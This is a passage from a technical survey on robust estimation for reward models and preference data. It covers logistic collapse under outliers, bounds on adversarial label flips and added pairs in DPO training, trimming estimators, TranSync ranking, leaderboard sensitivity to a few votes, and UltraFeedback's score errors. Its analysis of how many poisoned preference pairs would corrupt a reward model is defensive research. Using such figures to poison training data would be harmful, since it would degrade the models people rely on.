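A developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss such a change. Explosion is easier to notice because the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, become very large along with the estimates. They don't in a collapse, so the output looks like an ordinary fit to inputs that matter little. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) reports that adding five and then ten outliers to one class shrank a logistic slope towards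 zero, and that the LASSO, which drops inputs with weak effects, can then discard an input that matters.

Collapse would be particularly hard to recognise in a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, small margins mean that annotators find the two responses almost equally good, so a loss near log 2 (0.69 per pair) could simply reflect responses of similar quality. If the weights shrank but kept their direction, even the rankings would stay correct. But the reward would be too weak relative to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, and the language model would learn less from it than the labels justify.

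Croux and colleagues tested a remedy called *weighted maximum likelihood*. It gives an observation a weight of 0 if its inputs lie too far from the centre of the data and a weight of 1 otherwise, then fits the model as usual. To keep outliers from distorting the centre and spread, the method estimates both from the most tightly clustered three quarters of the observations. In the simulation this left the slopes almost unbiased, with errors of about 0.006 on average, and accuracy stayed at 63.5%. On clean data, however, the mean squared error of the slopes was nearly twice that of the ordinary fit, because the weighting also removed distant observations with correct labels.

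### What the bound means for 160,000 preference pairs

For a realistic example, take *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), which trains on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. Each response is described by 384 features from a small text-embedding model. The paper's version of DPO makes log-probabilities linear in these features, so it is a logistic regression with a fixed offset for each pair. Adding 2 × 384 = 768 pairs, or 0.48% of the enlarged dataset, would be enough to collapse an ordinary logistic fit with 384 slopes, if the added pairs could have arbitrarily large features.

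The theorem gives a number that always suffices, but far fewer can be enough. For a reward head, one added pair can drive the fitted weights to zero. At zero weights every margin is 0, so each pair pulls the weights along its own feature difference *v* with strength one half. These pulls balance when the *v*'s sum to zero, and because the loss is convex, zero is then the best fit. If the original *v*'s sum to *S*, adding a single pair with feature difference −*S* brings the total to zero. That pair may have to be very large. With 160,000 original pairs whose average *v* has length 0.1, for example, its feature difference must have length 16,000.

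No such pair can exist in the dataset that Yang, Xu and Lai use, because they scale the features. Every response has a feature vector of length at most 1, so no feature difference can be longer than 2. The gradient that one pair contributes to a linear head is

$$-(1-\sigma(w\cdot v))\,v,$$

and the factor in front of *v* lies between 0 and 1. One label's pull therefore never exceeds the length of its feature difference, however wrong the label is. Cancelling a sum of length 16,000 would take at least 8,000 added pairs, or about 5% of the enlarged dataset. An adversary who flipped existing labels would need at least 4,000 flips, or 2.5%, since each flip changes the sum by at most 4. The 768 pairs could remove less than a tenth of it.

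These figures assume that the average *v* has a length of 0.1. If winners and losers differed less consistently and the length were only 0.01, 800 added pairs might be enough. Scaling the features blocks the construction in the theorem, which needs points arbitrarily far out, but how much corruption training can then tolerate depends on the strength of the original signal. The calculation also favours the adversary by assuming that every added pair has the maximum length and points exactly against the average preference. Real texts are unlikely to yield thousands of such pairs.

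*On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives more general conditions under which influence is bounded. They apply to a family of methods that includes kernel logistic regression, a version of logistic regression that can fit curved boundaries.

Even when there is an upper limit on how hard a label can pull on the model, some labels pull much harder than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, grouped preference pairs by how wrong the reward model was about them. Within each group, the gradient still grew with the distance between the two responses' final-layer features. In RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances, often because the correct and incorrect solutions differed by one step, and they received the weakest updates. Safety pairs, which contrast a refusal with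 a harmful answer, had much larger distances. Accidentally flipping the label on a safety pair would therefore tend to do more damage than flipping one on a reasoning pair.

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its feature distance and multiplies it by a running average of those distances. It improved accuracy on reasoning pairs by more than 5%. They designed it to help the model learn from subtle comparisons, but it also limits leverage, since a distant pair no longer affects training more than a close one with the same error. However, NormBT gives more weight to pairs of nearly identical responses. If annotators chose between those responses almost at random, it would amplify the noise, so its benefit probably depends on how carefully someone has checked the close pairs.

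### Overlap, separation and the limits of any estimator

Computer-vision methods are robust largely because they ignore bad matches completely. Ignoring badly fitted observations in logistic regression can leave no finite best fit, because one exists only if every linear boundary misclassifies some of the remaining observations.

If some set of weights gives every preference pair a positive margin, as with a minimal sample of 4,096 pairs, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum. This is *complete separation*. *Quasi-complete separation* is similar, except that some observations lie exactly on the boundary. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the classical result that the estimate exists if and only if the data overlap. By a classical counting argument, a head with 4,096 features can perfectly fit 8,192 coin-flip labels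 about half the time, and in those cases the data do not overlap.

In *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999) worked out how many observations one has to remove from some standard datasets to eliminate the overlap. Their algorithm projects the data onto many directions, counts the removals needed in each, and keeps the smallest count.

| Dataset | Observations | Inputs | Removals that leave no finite fit | Removals that allow a perfect fit |
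|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaso-constriction | 39 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cancer remission | 27 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Food stamps | 150 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Birth weight | 189 | 10 | 5 | 47 |
| Blood-clot filters | 3,200 | 4 | 213 | 458 |
| Haemophilia carriers | 52 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns can differ a lot when an input is rare in one class. In the food-stamp data, for example, only six participants in the programme had a particular tenancy status. Without those six, tenancy has no finite best-fitting weight, even though the classes still overlap on the other inputs.

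This small margin also limits other estimators. Christmann (1994), in *Least median of weighted squares in logistic regression with large strata*, proved that no estimator meeting a weak condition can have a high breakdown point for binary data. Croux and colleagues explain that replacing as many observations as there are in the overlap sends any sensible estimator to infinity. Added outliers can't do this because, unlike replacements, they always leave the original overlap in the data. Flipping labels can also remove the overlap, since an observation on the wrong side of the boundary is on the right side after the flip. Flipping 5 of the 189 birth-weight labels would therefore leave no finite fit.

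This kind of corruption makes the data look cleaner than they are. An adversary who wanted to drive a reward model's weights to infinity would have to flip every label that disagreed with the model, and large preference datasets contain many such labels. If the best linear head misranked 30% of 160,000 pairs, a perfect fit would require 48,000 flips, although a rare feature could reduce the number needed for an infinite weight, as tenancy did. Developers also commonly penalise large weights or stop training early, which keeps the weights finite even without overlap. The breakdown described by Christmann's theorem is therefore less of a threat to reward models than collapse is. The theorem does show that no breakdown point near one half can hold for every binary dataset, whereas robust alternatives to least squares can achieve one in linear regression when the inputs are correct.

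### Why trimming the worst labels goes wrong

Suppose we fit the model, drop the labels that fit worst, and refit. When ten annotators split nine to one between two responses, the single dissenting vote fits worst. Dropping it leaves nine votes that all agree, so the best-fitting margin becomes infinite.

The same problem exists without unanimous votes. At a margin of 2, an honest annotator picks the better response with probability 0.88, and each such label pulls the margin up with strength 0.12. The annotator picks the other response with probability 0.12, and that label pulls the margin down with strength 0.88. The expected pulls are equal, 0.105 in each direction, so ordinary maximum likelihood finds the right margin. Trimming by fit removes labels that pull down, so the margin grows. The remaining dissenting labels then fit even worse, and the next round of trimming removes more of them.

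In *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, Čížek (2006) proves that this imbalance exists at any trimming share strictly between zero and one. The true weights are therefore not the solution to trimming by fit, even when every label is uncorrupted. Regression on ratings is different because errors in both directions can be large, and trimming can remove both kinds.

The vaso-constriction data show how hard it can be to tell an outlier from ordinary noise. Two of the 39 observations, numbers 4 and 18, have a very large effect on the fit. As Künsch and colleagues gradually tightened the limit on influence, the weights of these two fell to 0.25 and 0.29, the slopes rose from 5.2 and 4.6 to 10.0 and 8.9, and the standard errors more than doubled. They also tried a redescending method, which immediately gave both observations zero weight and then ran into computational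 difficulties. By Christmann and Rousseeuw's count, removing one more observation after that separates the data completely. We can't tell from the labels whether the two points are errors that roughly halve the slopes or most of the available evidence that the outcome is uncertain.

Künsch and colleagues found a milder case in the food-stamp data, where reducing the weight of two influential people and seven others changed the estimated effect of income from −0.33 to −1.10. All nine are among the 17 people whose removal would separate the data if tenancy is left out of the model. As the researchers point out, any reasonable estimator therefore has to use these outliers to some extent.

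### Remedies and their costs

*Hidden logistic regression* solves only the separation problem. *Robustness against separation and outliers in logistic regression* (2003) assumes that each recorded label is closely related to an unobserved true label but may differ from it. The method replaces 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values and fits an ordinary logistic regression. With the default setting in Rousseeuw and Christmann's code, *MEL* (2001), 0 and 1 become about 0.005 and 0.995 when the two labels are equally common. The best-fitting margin for a pair on which every label agrees is then log 201, or 5.3, instead of infinity.

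Developers of reward models use the same idea under the name label smoothing, and Xie and colleagues compare it with NormBT as one of their baselines. It does little against outliers, because a badly wrong label keeps 99.5% of its influence on the fit. The 2003 paper therefore adds weights to deal with them.

Another option is to limit the loss itself, as Bianco and Yohai's estimator does. *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression* (Croux and Haesbroeck, 2003) shows how to choose that loss so that a robust fit exists exactly when the ordinary one does. The estimator therefore cannot help when the data are already separated.

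Čížek's remedy is to trim without looking at the labels. For each observation, his estimator takes the smaller of the model's two label probabilities, then drops the observations where this value is lowest. For preference pairs, that means dropping those with the largest margins in either direction, whether or not the label agrees. This removes the opposing pulls from agreeing and disagreeing labels together, so they stay balanced. Čížek proves that the estimator converges to the true weights as clean data accumulate.

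He compared these methods on samples of 100 observations with two inputs. In the contaminated samples, 5% of the observations had the wrong label and had their inputs shifted by either 1.5 or 5 standard deviations. The table gives the mean squared error over 500 simulations. The methods that use trimming removed 25% of the observations.

| Method | Clean data | Shift of 1.5 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
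| Maximum likelihood | 0.26 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, weighted by leverage | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Bianco–Yohai | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.33 |
| Bianco–Yohai, weighted by leverage | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Symmetric trimming | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, weighted using symmetric trimming | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Weighting by leverage works very well against distant outliers but fails against moderate ones, which lie inside its cut-off. This seriously limits its use for reward models with scaled features, where no response can be far out. Feature differences still vary in length, and Yang, Xu and Lai defend DPO by removing the longest ones. But a method that uses only the features cannot distinguish a flipped pair of ordinary length from a correctly labelled one.

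The error of symmetric trimming changes little with contamination, but mostly because it is high everywhere. On clean data it is nearly four times that of maximum likelihood, which is still more accurate with moderate outliers. The version in the last row does much better by using the trimmed fit only to choose weights. It gives full weight to observations with predicted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and less weight to those with more confident predictions. Its error stays below 0.4 in all three columns, so it is the best choice here when you don't know what kind of outliers to expect. However, these are small samples with two inputs, so the ranking may not carry over to thousands of features.

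Trimming more doesn't always increase the tolerance. Suppose symmetric trimming keeps *k* of *n* observations. An adversary can change about *k*/2 observations into copies of others with the opposite label. The fit then keeps these contradictory pairs, trims everything else, and estimates all coefficients as zero. The breakdown point is therefore at most about *k*/(2*n*), and it is also limited by the trimmed share, (*n* − *k*)/*n*. Both limits equal one third when *k* is two thirds of *n*. Čížek thinks keeping three quarters of the observations is more realistic, since the overlap in a particular dataset may lower the tolerance further.

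Ordinary trimming can work when each observation is a group of many votes. For data with large groups, Christmann found an estimator with a breakdown point of about one half. Neykov and Müller's *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models* gives an example with nine groups of vaccinated people. In one group, the vaccine worked for 223 of 228 people. Their algorithm fits the model to some of the groups, keeps the eight that fit best, and refits the model to those eight, repeating until the selection stops changing. No step can increase the trimmed loss, but the algorithm may stop at a local minimum, so it starts from many small random subsets.

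Replacing one group with up to 1,000 invented failures and no successes moved the ordinary coefficients by 1.11 on average and the trimmed ones by only 0.07. Corrupting two groups moved the trimmed coefficients by 0.67, which is expected because the method drops only one group and has a breakdown point of 2/9.

Trimming is safer here because each group has both successes and failures, so any extreme prediction gives some of its members a very large loss, which helps prevent infinite weights. A group with only successes or only failures doesn't have this effect. In another example, Neykov and Müller left out two observations with no positive responses because their theory doesn't cover them.

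Preference datasets seldom have suitable groups. Many have only one label per pair, and even the three to five judgments per pair in HelpSteer2 are so few that they can all agree by chance. Rankings of a fixed set of items come closer to the grouped case, because the same two items can be compared many times.

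## Ranking from pairwise comparisons

Rankings of a fixed set of items are also the closest existing link between registration and preference data. Suppose annotators compare films two at a time and record by how many points one beats the other. If film *i* has an unknown score $s_i$, each comparison is a noisy measurement

$$y_{ij}=s_i-s_j+\text{noise}.$$

Computer-vision researchers solve the same equation to place thousands of laser scans on one map, a problem they call *translation synchronization*. In their version, $s_i$ is the position of scan *i* along one axis, and $y_{ij}$ is the offset between overlapping scans *i* and *j*. *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (d'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi, 2020) treats translation synchronization and ranking as the single problem of recovering points on a line from their differences. A robust method for scan positions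 therefore also works on preference data if each comparison includes a margin.

### Least squares on a comparison graph

Draw each item as a node and connect two nodes if someone has compared them. If the graph is connected and the measurements are exact, one can set any score to zero and find the rest by adding up differences along a path. With noise, the errors accumulate along the path. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, instead fit all the comparisons at once:

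$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-y_{ij})^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators compared *i* with *j*. At the solution, each item's score is the weighted average of the values that its comparisons imply, $s_j+y_{ij}$. The method, HodgeRank, is still in use: *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies it to language models.

The differences $y_{ij}$ can come from ratings, by averaging over people who rated both items, or from votes. If A wins 70% of its votes against B, then log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, estimates the difference in their Bradley–Terry scores. Araya, Karlé and Tyagi (2024), in *Dynamic Ranking and Translation Synchronization*, point out that this estimate is somewhat biased because its noise doesn't average to zero. The estimate also needs many votes per pair, because a single vote gives a share of 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

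### Finding a false comparison from a loop

Going round a loop of comparisons should lead back to the starting score, so for any three items

$$y_{AB}+y_{BC}+y_{CA}=0$$

apart from noise. This is *cycle consistency*. Suppose four items have true scores A = 3, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and someone compares every pair. Five comparisons are exact, but the sixth puts A 9 points below D instead of 3 points above.

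| Comparison | True difference | Recorded | Least-squares fit | Recorded minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| A − C | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| A − D | 3 | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| B − C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B − D | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C − D | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Least squares gives A = 0, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 3, which swaps the best and worst items. Summing the differences around each loop of three items locates the error. The sums are zero for A–B–C and B–C–D, but 12 for A–B–D and A–C–D. The only comparison the last two loops share is A − D, which also has the largest residual.

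Locating the error takes more than one loop. With only A, B and D, least squares would leave a residual of 4 on each comparison, so the residuals wouldn't show which one was false. Some errors don't show up in any loop. If all three of D's comparisons overrate it by 5 points, every loop still closes, because a loop through D uses two of those comparisons in opposite directions and their errors cancel.

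### TranSync

Huang, Liang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called TranSync in *Translation Synchronization via Truncated Least Squares* (2017). It uses the same truncation as TEASER, but in a much simpler way and on scores on a line instead of rotations.

1. Fit all the comparisons by ordinary least squares.
2. Set a threshold δ equal to the largest residual.
3. Keep only the comparisons whose residual under the latest fit is below δ, and refit the scores to those.
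4. Multiply δ by a constant *c* below 1 and return to step 3. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when the remaining comparisons no longer connect all the items.

In the four-item example, δ starts at 6, which excludes the comparison A − D, and the next fit recovers all four scores exactly. The algorithm rechecks every comparison each round, so one dropped early can return if it is consistent with a later fit. As in graduated non-convexity, the first fit uses all the data and the loss becomes stricter step by step. Each refit takes little computation because it starts from the previous scores and repeatedly replaces each score with the average of the values implied by its comparisons.

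If annotators have compared every pair and fewer than one sixth of each item's comparisons are wrong, TranSync gets close to the true scores from any starting point, provided the threshold shrinks slowly enough. With 10% of each item's comparisons wrong, for example, *c* has to be above 0.5. The remaining error in the scores depends only on the noise in the correct comparisons. This guarantee holds however far off the wrong comparisons are, even if an adversary chooses the errors.

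No algorithm can guarantee recovery when more than 25% of the comparisons are wrong. To prove this, Huang, Liang and colleagues split the items into two equal groups. All comparisons within a group are correct, but half of those between the groups are wrong, all by the same amount *b*. About half of all comparisons run between the groups, so a quarter of the total are wrong. Two answers then fit the data equally well, the true one and one with a whole group shifted by *b*.

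An adversary who only wants to move one item needs to corrupt far fewer comparisons. With 100 items and one comparison for each of the 4,950 pairs, every item has 99 comparisons. Fifty false ones that agree with each other outnumber the 49 true ones, so corrupting about 1% of the data is enough to misplace that item. The one-sixth guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it also assumes a limit on the wrong comparisons for each item.

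Random errors are much easier to tolerate, as in registration. The second guarantee assumes that each comparison is correct with probability *p* and otherwise has an error drawn uniformly from a fixed range, which may lie mostly or entirely on one side of zero. Minimising absolute errors fails if more than half of all comparisons err in the same direction. TranSync can succeed even then, provided *p* exceeds a constant divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$, where *n* is the number of items. This threshold falls very slowly as *n* grows, dropping by less than a third between a thousand items and a million.

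The simulations used this kind of random error. The table compares TranSync with a solver that minimizes absolute error, when correct comparisons were accurate to within 0.01. In the uneven graphs, some items had many more comparisons than others.

| Items | Comparisons per item | Wrong | Median error, absolute loss | Median error, TranSync | Largest error, absolute loss | Largest error, TranSync |
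|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 200, even | 60% | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | about 200, uneven | 60% | 0.176 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.009 |
| 20,000 | about 60, even | 20% | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 20,000 | about 60, uneven | 20% | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.759 | 0.011 |

TranSync was also about five times faster in most of these tests. But some of its advantage in accuracy may come from the competing method's solver, which updated one score at a time. When minimizing absolute errors, that procedure can get stuck before it reaches the minimum.

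The researchers then used two real datasets. The first had 6,000 laser scans from a drive around a city block and about 140,000 pairwise alignments, with about 35% of each scan's alignments false. TranSync recovered the shape of the route, and the absolute-error solver failed completely. The second was used to rank 17,070 Netflix films from differences between ratings that the same users gave in the same month. For six films that Jiang and colleagues had studied earlier, TranSync's final order matched that of a large review site, while its first, untruncated fit reversed two pairs of neighbouring films. But the films in each pair were only one point apart on the review site, on what appears to be a 100-point scale, so this is very weak evidence that truncation improved the ranking.

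TranSync's weakness is that its first fit includes all the false comparisons. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) addresses this for rotations by estimating from the loops how wrong each measurement is and using those estimates to set the initial weights.

### Loops of binary votes

Loops are much less informative when each comparison is a single vote. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the three comparisons around a loop can never sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues note that the sum has size 1 when the votes fit some order and 3 when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. Flipping the vote between A and C creates a cycle, but flipping either of the other two votes produces a different valid order and so goes unnoticed.

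A cycle doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one honest vote, a quarter of the possible outcomes are cycles. A group can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote even when every member ranks the three consistently, and one person can do the same when weighing several criteria. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that cycles are common when language models act as judges, and more common with weaker judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) filters out inconsistent patterns of comparisons before computing a ranking. This may remove bad judgments, but it could also remove valid evidence that several models are about equally good.

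Most preference datasets for training have no loops. When a prompt has only two responses, its comparison graph is a single edge. Developers could create loops by collecting three or more responses per prompt and comparing every pair. Leaderboards get loops by treating each language model as one item across all prompts.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the top of such a ranking. They call a ranking top-*k* robust at level α if no removal of at most a fraction α of the votes can change which models are in the top *k*.

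Trying every subset is impossible, so they used an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed for economics. Removing vote *n* changes the fitted scores by roughly

$$H^{-1}g_n,$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of that vote's loss and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The method takes one model inside the top *k* and one outside, starting with the closest pair. It estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ranking exactly. Every change that it reports is therefore real, but it can miss smaller sets, because some votes matter only in combination.

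The table shows how many removals were enough to change first place. Two sports datasets are included for comparison.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
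| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were losses by one of them to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets like these have the most influence. If a model should win 95% of the time, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win. GPT-5.1 preferred GPT-4's answer both times, so these may have been poor votes. But the method picked them because they were upsets, and a second judge would probably disagree with many upsets even if the votes were honest.

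Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In each of the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial. The number of removals needed to change the leader also depended on how close the top models were. It was 38 when the second-placed model's games were excluded, and 63 when the games of the second- to fifth-placed models were excluded.

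MT-Bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Another possible reason is that it ranks only six models, so the top model may have had a larger lead.

### The flip threshold

A calculation with two items explains most of this. Suppose A wins a share *p* of its votes against B, with *p* above one half. Flipping a fraction *f* of all the votes from A to B leaves A with *p* − *f*, so its lead disappears when

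$$f=p-\tfrac12 .$$

Erasing A's lead by flipping votes to B takes 20% of the votes at *p* = 0.70 and 1% at *p* = 0.51. Removing A's votes is half as effective, because each removal takes a vote from A without giving one to B. Erasing the lead this way takes a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the votes, which is 40% at *p* = 0.70 and 2% at *p* = 0.51.

Real leaderboards come close to this two-to-one ratio. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the fewest removals or flips that would change first place. They needed 92 removals or 46 flips for the human votes in MT-Bench, 50 or 25 in Vision Arena, and 5 or 3 in Chatbot Arena. WebDev Arena was an exception, with 179 removals or 12 flips. Their search probably missed a smaller set of removals, since Huang, Shen and colleagues displaced the same leader with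 18.

Collecting more votes doesn't raise the threshold. With a million votes and *p* = 0.51, A's lead is 20 times its standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Flipping 1% of the votes would still erase it. That takes 10,000 flips, compared with 10 for a thousand votes, but the fraction is the same. Broderick and colleagues prove similarly that a regression's sensitivity to removing a fixed fraction of the data depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise, and doesn't vanish as the dataset grows. In their simulations, removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of an estimate even though the model was exactly right and there were no gross outliers.

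### Close races and defective estimators

A small fraction of corrupted labels can change a ranking because the estimator is bad or because the items are nearly tied. Suppose nine annotators say that A is better than B by 1 point and a tenth annotator says that B is better by 100. Least squares puts B ahead by 9.1 points. The estimator causes this error, and truncated least squares corrects it, putting A ahead by 1.

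If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the median vote gives the majority winner. The median has about the highest breakdown point possible, but this doesn't guarantee that the estimate keeps the correct sign when the honest votes are almost evenly split, such as 51–49.

A robust loss can't help with two items. Let ℓ(*m*) be any loss that is lower for a positive margin than for the same margin with a minus sign, and let *m* be A's score minus B's. The average loss is

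$$p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m).$$

Changing a positive *m* to −*m* raises the average loss by (2*p* − 1)(ℓ(−*m*) − ℓ(*m*)), which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. The best fit therefore never puts B ahead, whether the loss is logistic, truncated or redescending. Likewise, it never puts A ahead once flips have pushed A's share below one half. The choice of loss affects the size of the fitted lead but not the flip threshold, which is *p* − 1/2.

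With many items, a robust loss can change the order, because it can discount votes that conflict with the rest of the ranking. In Chatbot Arena, a redescending loss would give little weight to GPT-4's two surprising defeats and might well swap the top two models. The new order wouldn't necessarily be better, because honest votes include upsets. Discounting upsets while keeping the expected wins exaggerates the lead of strong models over weak ones, as with trimming in logistic regression. Discounting also favours models that have played many weak opponents, since they have more upset losses to discount.

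Better data would help more with close races. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest prompts that separate the models better, more careful annotation, and asking voters how confident they are. Better prompts would move *p* away from one half, which would raise the threshold. Confidence ratings would supply some of the missing margins, which would make loops more informative and let methods like TranSync look for false comparisons. They would also bring back wrong scores, since a careless voter could report a strong preference for the worse answer.

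## Wrong scores in rating datasets

UltraFeedback, a widely used public training set of responses rated by GPT-4, contained gross scoring errors. About 2,000 responses that GPT-4 had criticised harshly had top scores, and developers then built preference pairs in which these responses were preferred.

### How useless responses became winners

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and took four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models, 255,864 in total. GPT-4 rated the four responses to each prompt side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it wrote a critique of each response on its own and gave it one overall score out of 10.

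DPO trains on pairs of responses, so scores have to be converted into pairs first. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes the usual conversion, in which the response with the highest overall score becomes the winner and a random one of the other three becomes the loser. Hugging Face trained Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on pairs of this kind.

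In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted pairs of UltraFeedback responses by the winner's score and read the ones at the top. Some winners had a score of 10 but a very negative critique. One was an empty response to a request to act as a bank's customer-service chatbot. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, by an Argilla developer (dvsrepo, 2023), reported that scores of 1 or less had become high scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Those are ten times 1, 0.8 and 0.75, so a conversion step may have treated low scores as fractions and multiplied them by ten.

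A colleague ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques and found about 1,800 winning responses with a score of 10 but a negative critique. Argilla soon estimated that there were about 2,000 problem cases. The true number could be higher, because the classifier rated the critique of the empty response as 99% positive. Argilla found this error by reading examples, though methods such as Hölder-DPO now try to detect mislabelled pairs automatically.

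### Why 0.8% of the scores mattered

Two thousand wrong scores are only 0.8% of all 255,864 scores, but 2,000 false winners affect 3.1% of the pairs, because each prompt has only one winner. The false winners were concentrated among the highest scores, making up roughly a fifth of the 9,964 winners that scored 9 or more. Within that group, higher scores went with more negative critiques (correlation −0.60).

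Picking the highest of several scores multiplies the error rate. If a fraction *q* of scores turn into false 10s at random, and each prompt has *k* responses, the share of prompts with at least one false 10 is

$$1-(1-q)^k,$$

which is close to *kq* when *q* is small. At *q* = 0.8%, that is 3.2% of prompts with four responses and about 12% with sixteen. Developers who sample more responses per prompt to get better winners would therefore also get more false ones.

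The false 10s also went to responses that deserved the lowest score, so the response paired with each as the loser was probably better, which means the pair's label was flipped. A false 10 for the best of four responses would have changed nothing, since that response would have won anyway.

A robust loss might not have helped, even for a reward model trained directly on the overall scores. If the conversion step changed every score of 1 or less, nearly all the worst responses had consistently high scores. A robust estimator can detect these scores as outliers only if the model represents the responses as similar to others with correct low scores, such as 2s and 3s. The corrupted fraction among the worst responses matters here, and it could be close to 100% even though the overall fraction is 0.8%. Taking a median was also impossible, because each response had only one overall score.

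Argilla ignored the overall scores and ranked responses by the mean of their four aspect ratings. This worked because the error had affected only the overall scores. The mean gives limited protection against false aspect ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, one false rating can move the mean of four by at most a point. A response rated 1, 1, 2 and 1 has a mean of 1.25, and changing its first rating to 5 raises that to 2.25. It would then beat a response that averages 2, but not one that averages 4.

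Wang and colleagues write in an appendix to HelpSteer2-Preference that Zephyr's pairs already used the mean aspect rating. But Argilla, which compared the two versions of the data, says that Zephyr used the critique scores and that Argilla itself switched to the mean rating.

### The effect on trained models

Argilla used the new pairs to train a model called Notus. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Notus differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. The two models performed almost equally well. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older model, Notus won 91.42% of the time and Zephyr 90.60%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

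Switching to aspect ratings changed the winner in about half of the pairs, while the known errors affected only about 3%. Most of the changes therefore came from GPT-4 ranking responses differently when it rated aspects than when it gave an overall score, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false scores. Argilla did not establish which kind of score would work better on repaired data.

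Cui and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in their own reward models. A model trained partly on aspect ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 69.9% when overall scores replaced the aspect ratings. Most of the gap came from WebGPT, where accuracy was 65.2% with aspect ratings and 62.0% with overall scores. They suggest that separate aspects allow more precise judgments, or that GPT-4 applies steadier standards when it sees all four responses together. The error could also explain part of the gap if their overall scores already contained it.

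GPT-4's ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than the false 10s. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.0% accuracy for GPT-4 as a judge on RewardBench. An additional 3% error rate would be hard to see in a benchmark score. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback have done little better than guessing on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, but so have models trained on HH-RLHF, which has human labels and never went through this conversion.

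The false scores therefore did little damage, or at least too little for these tests to detect. This offers some reassurance about a 3% flip rate, but nobody has published a comparison in which only those 2,000 pairs change.

### Keeping the three closest judgments

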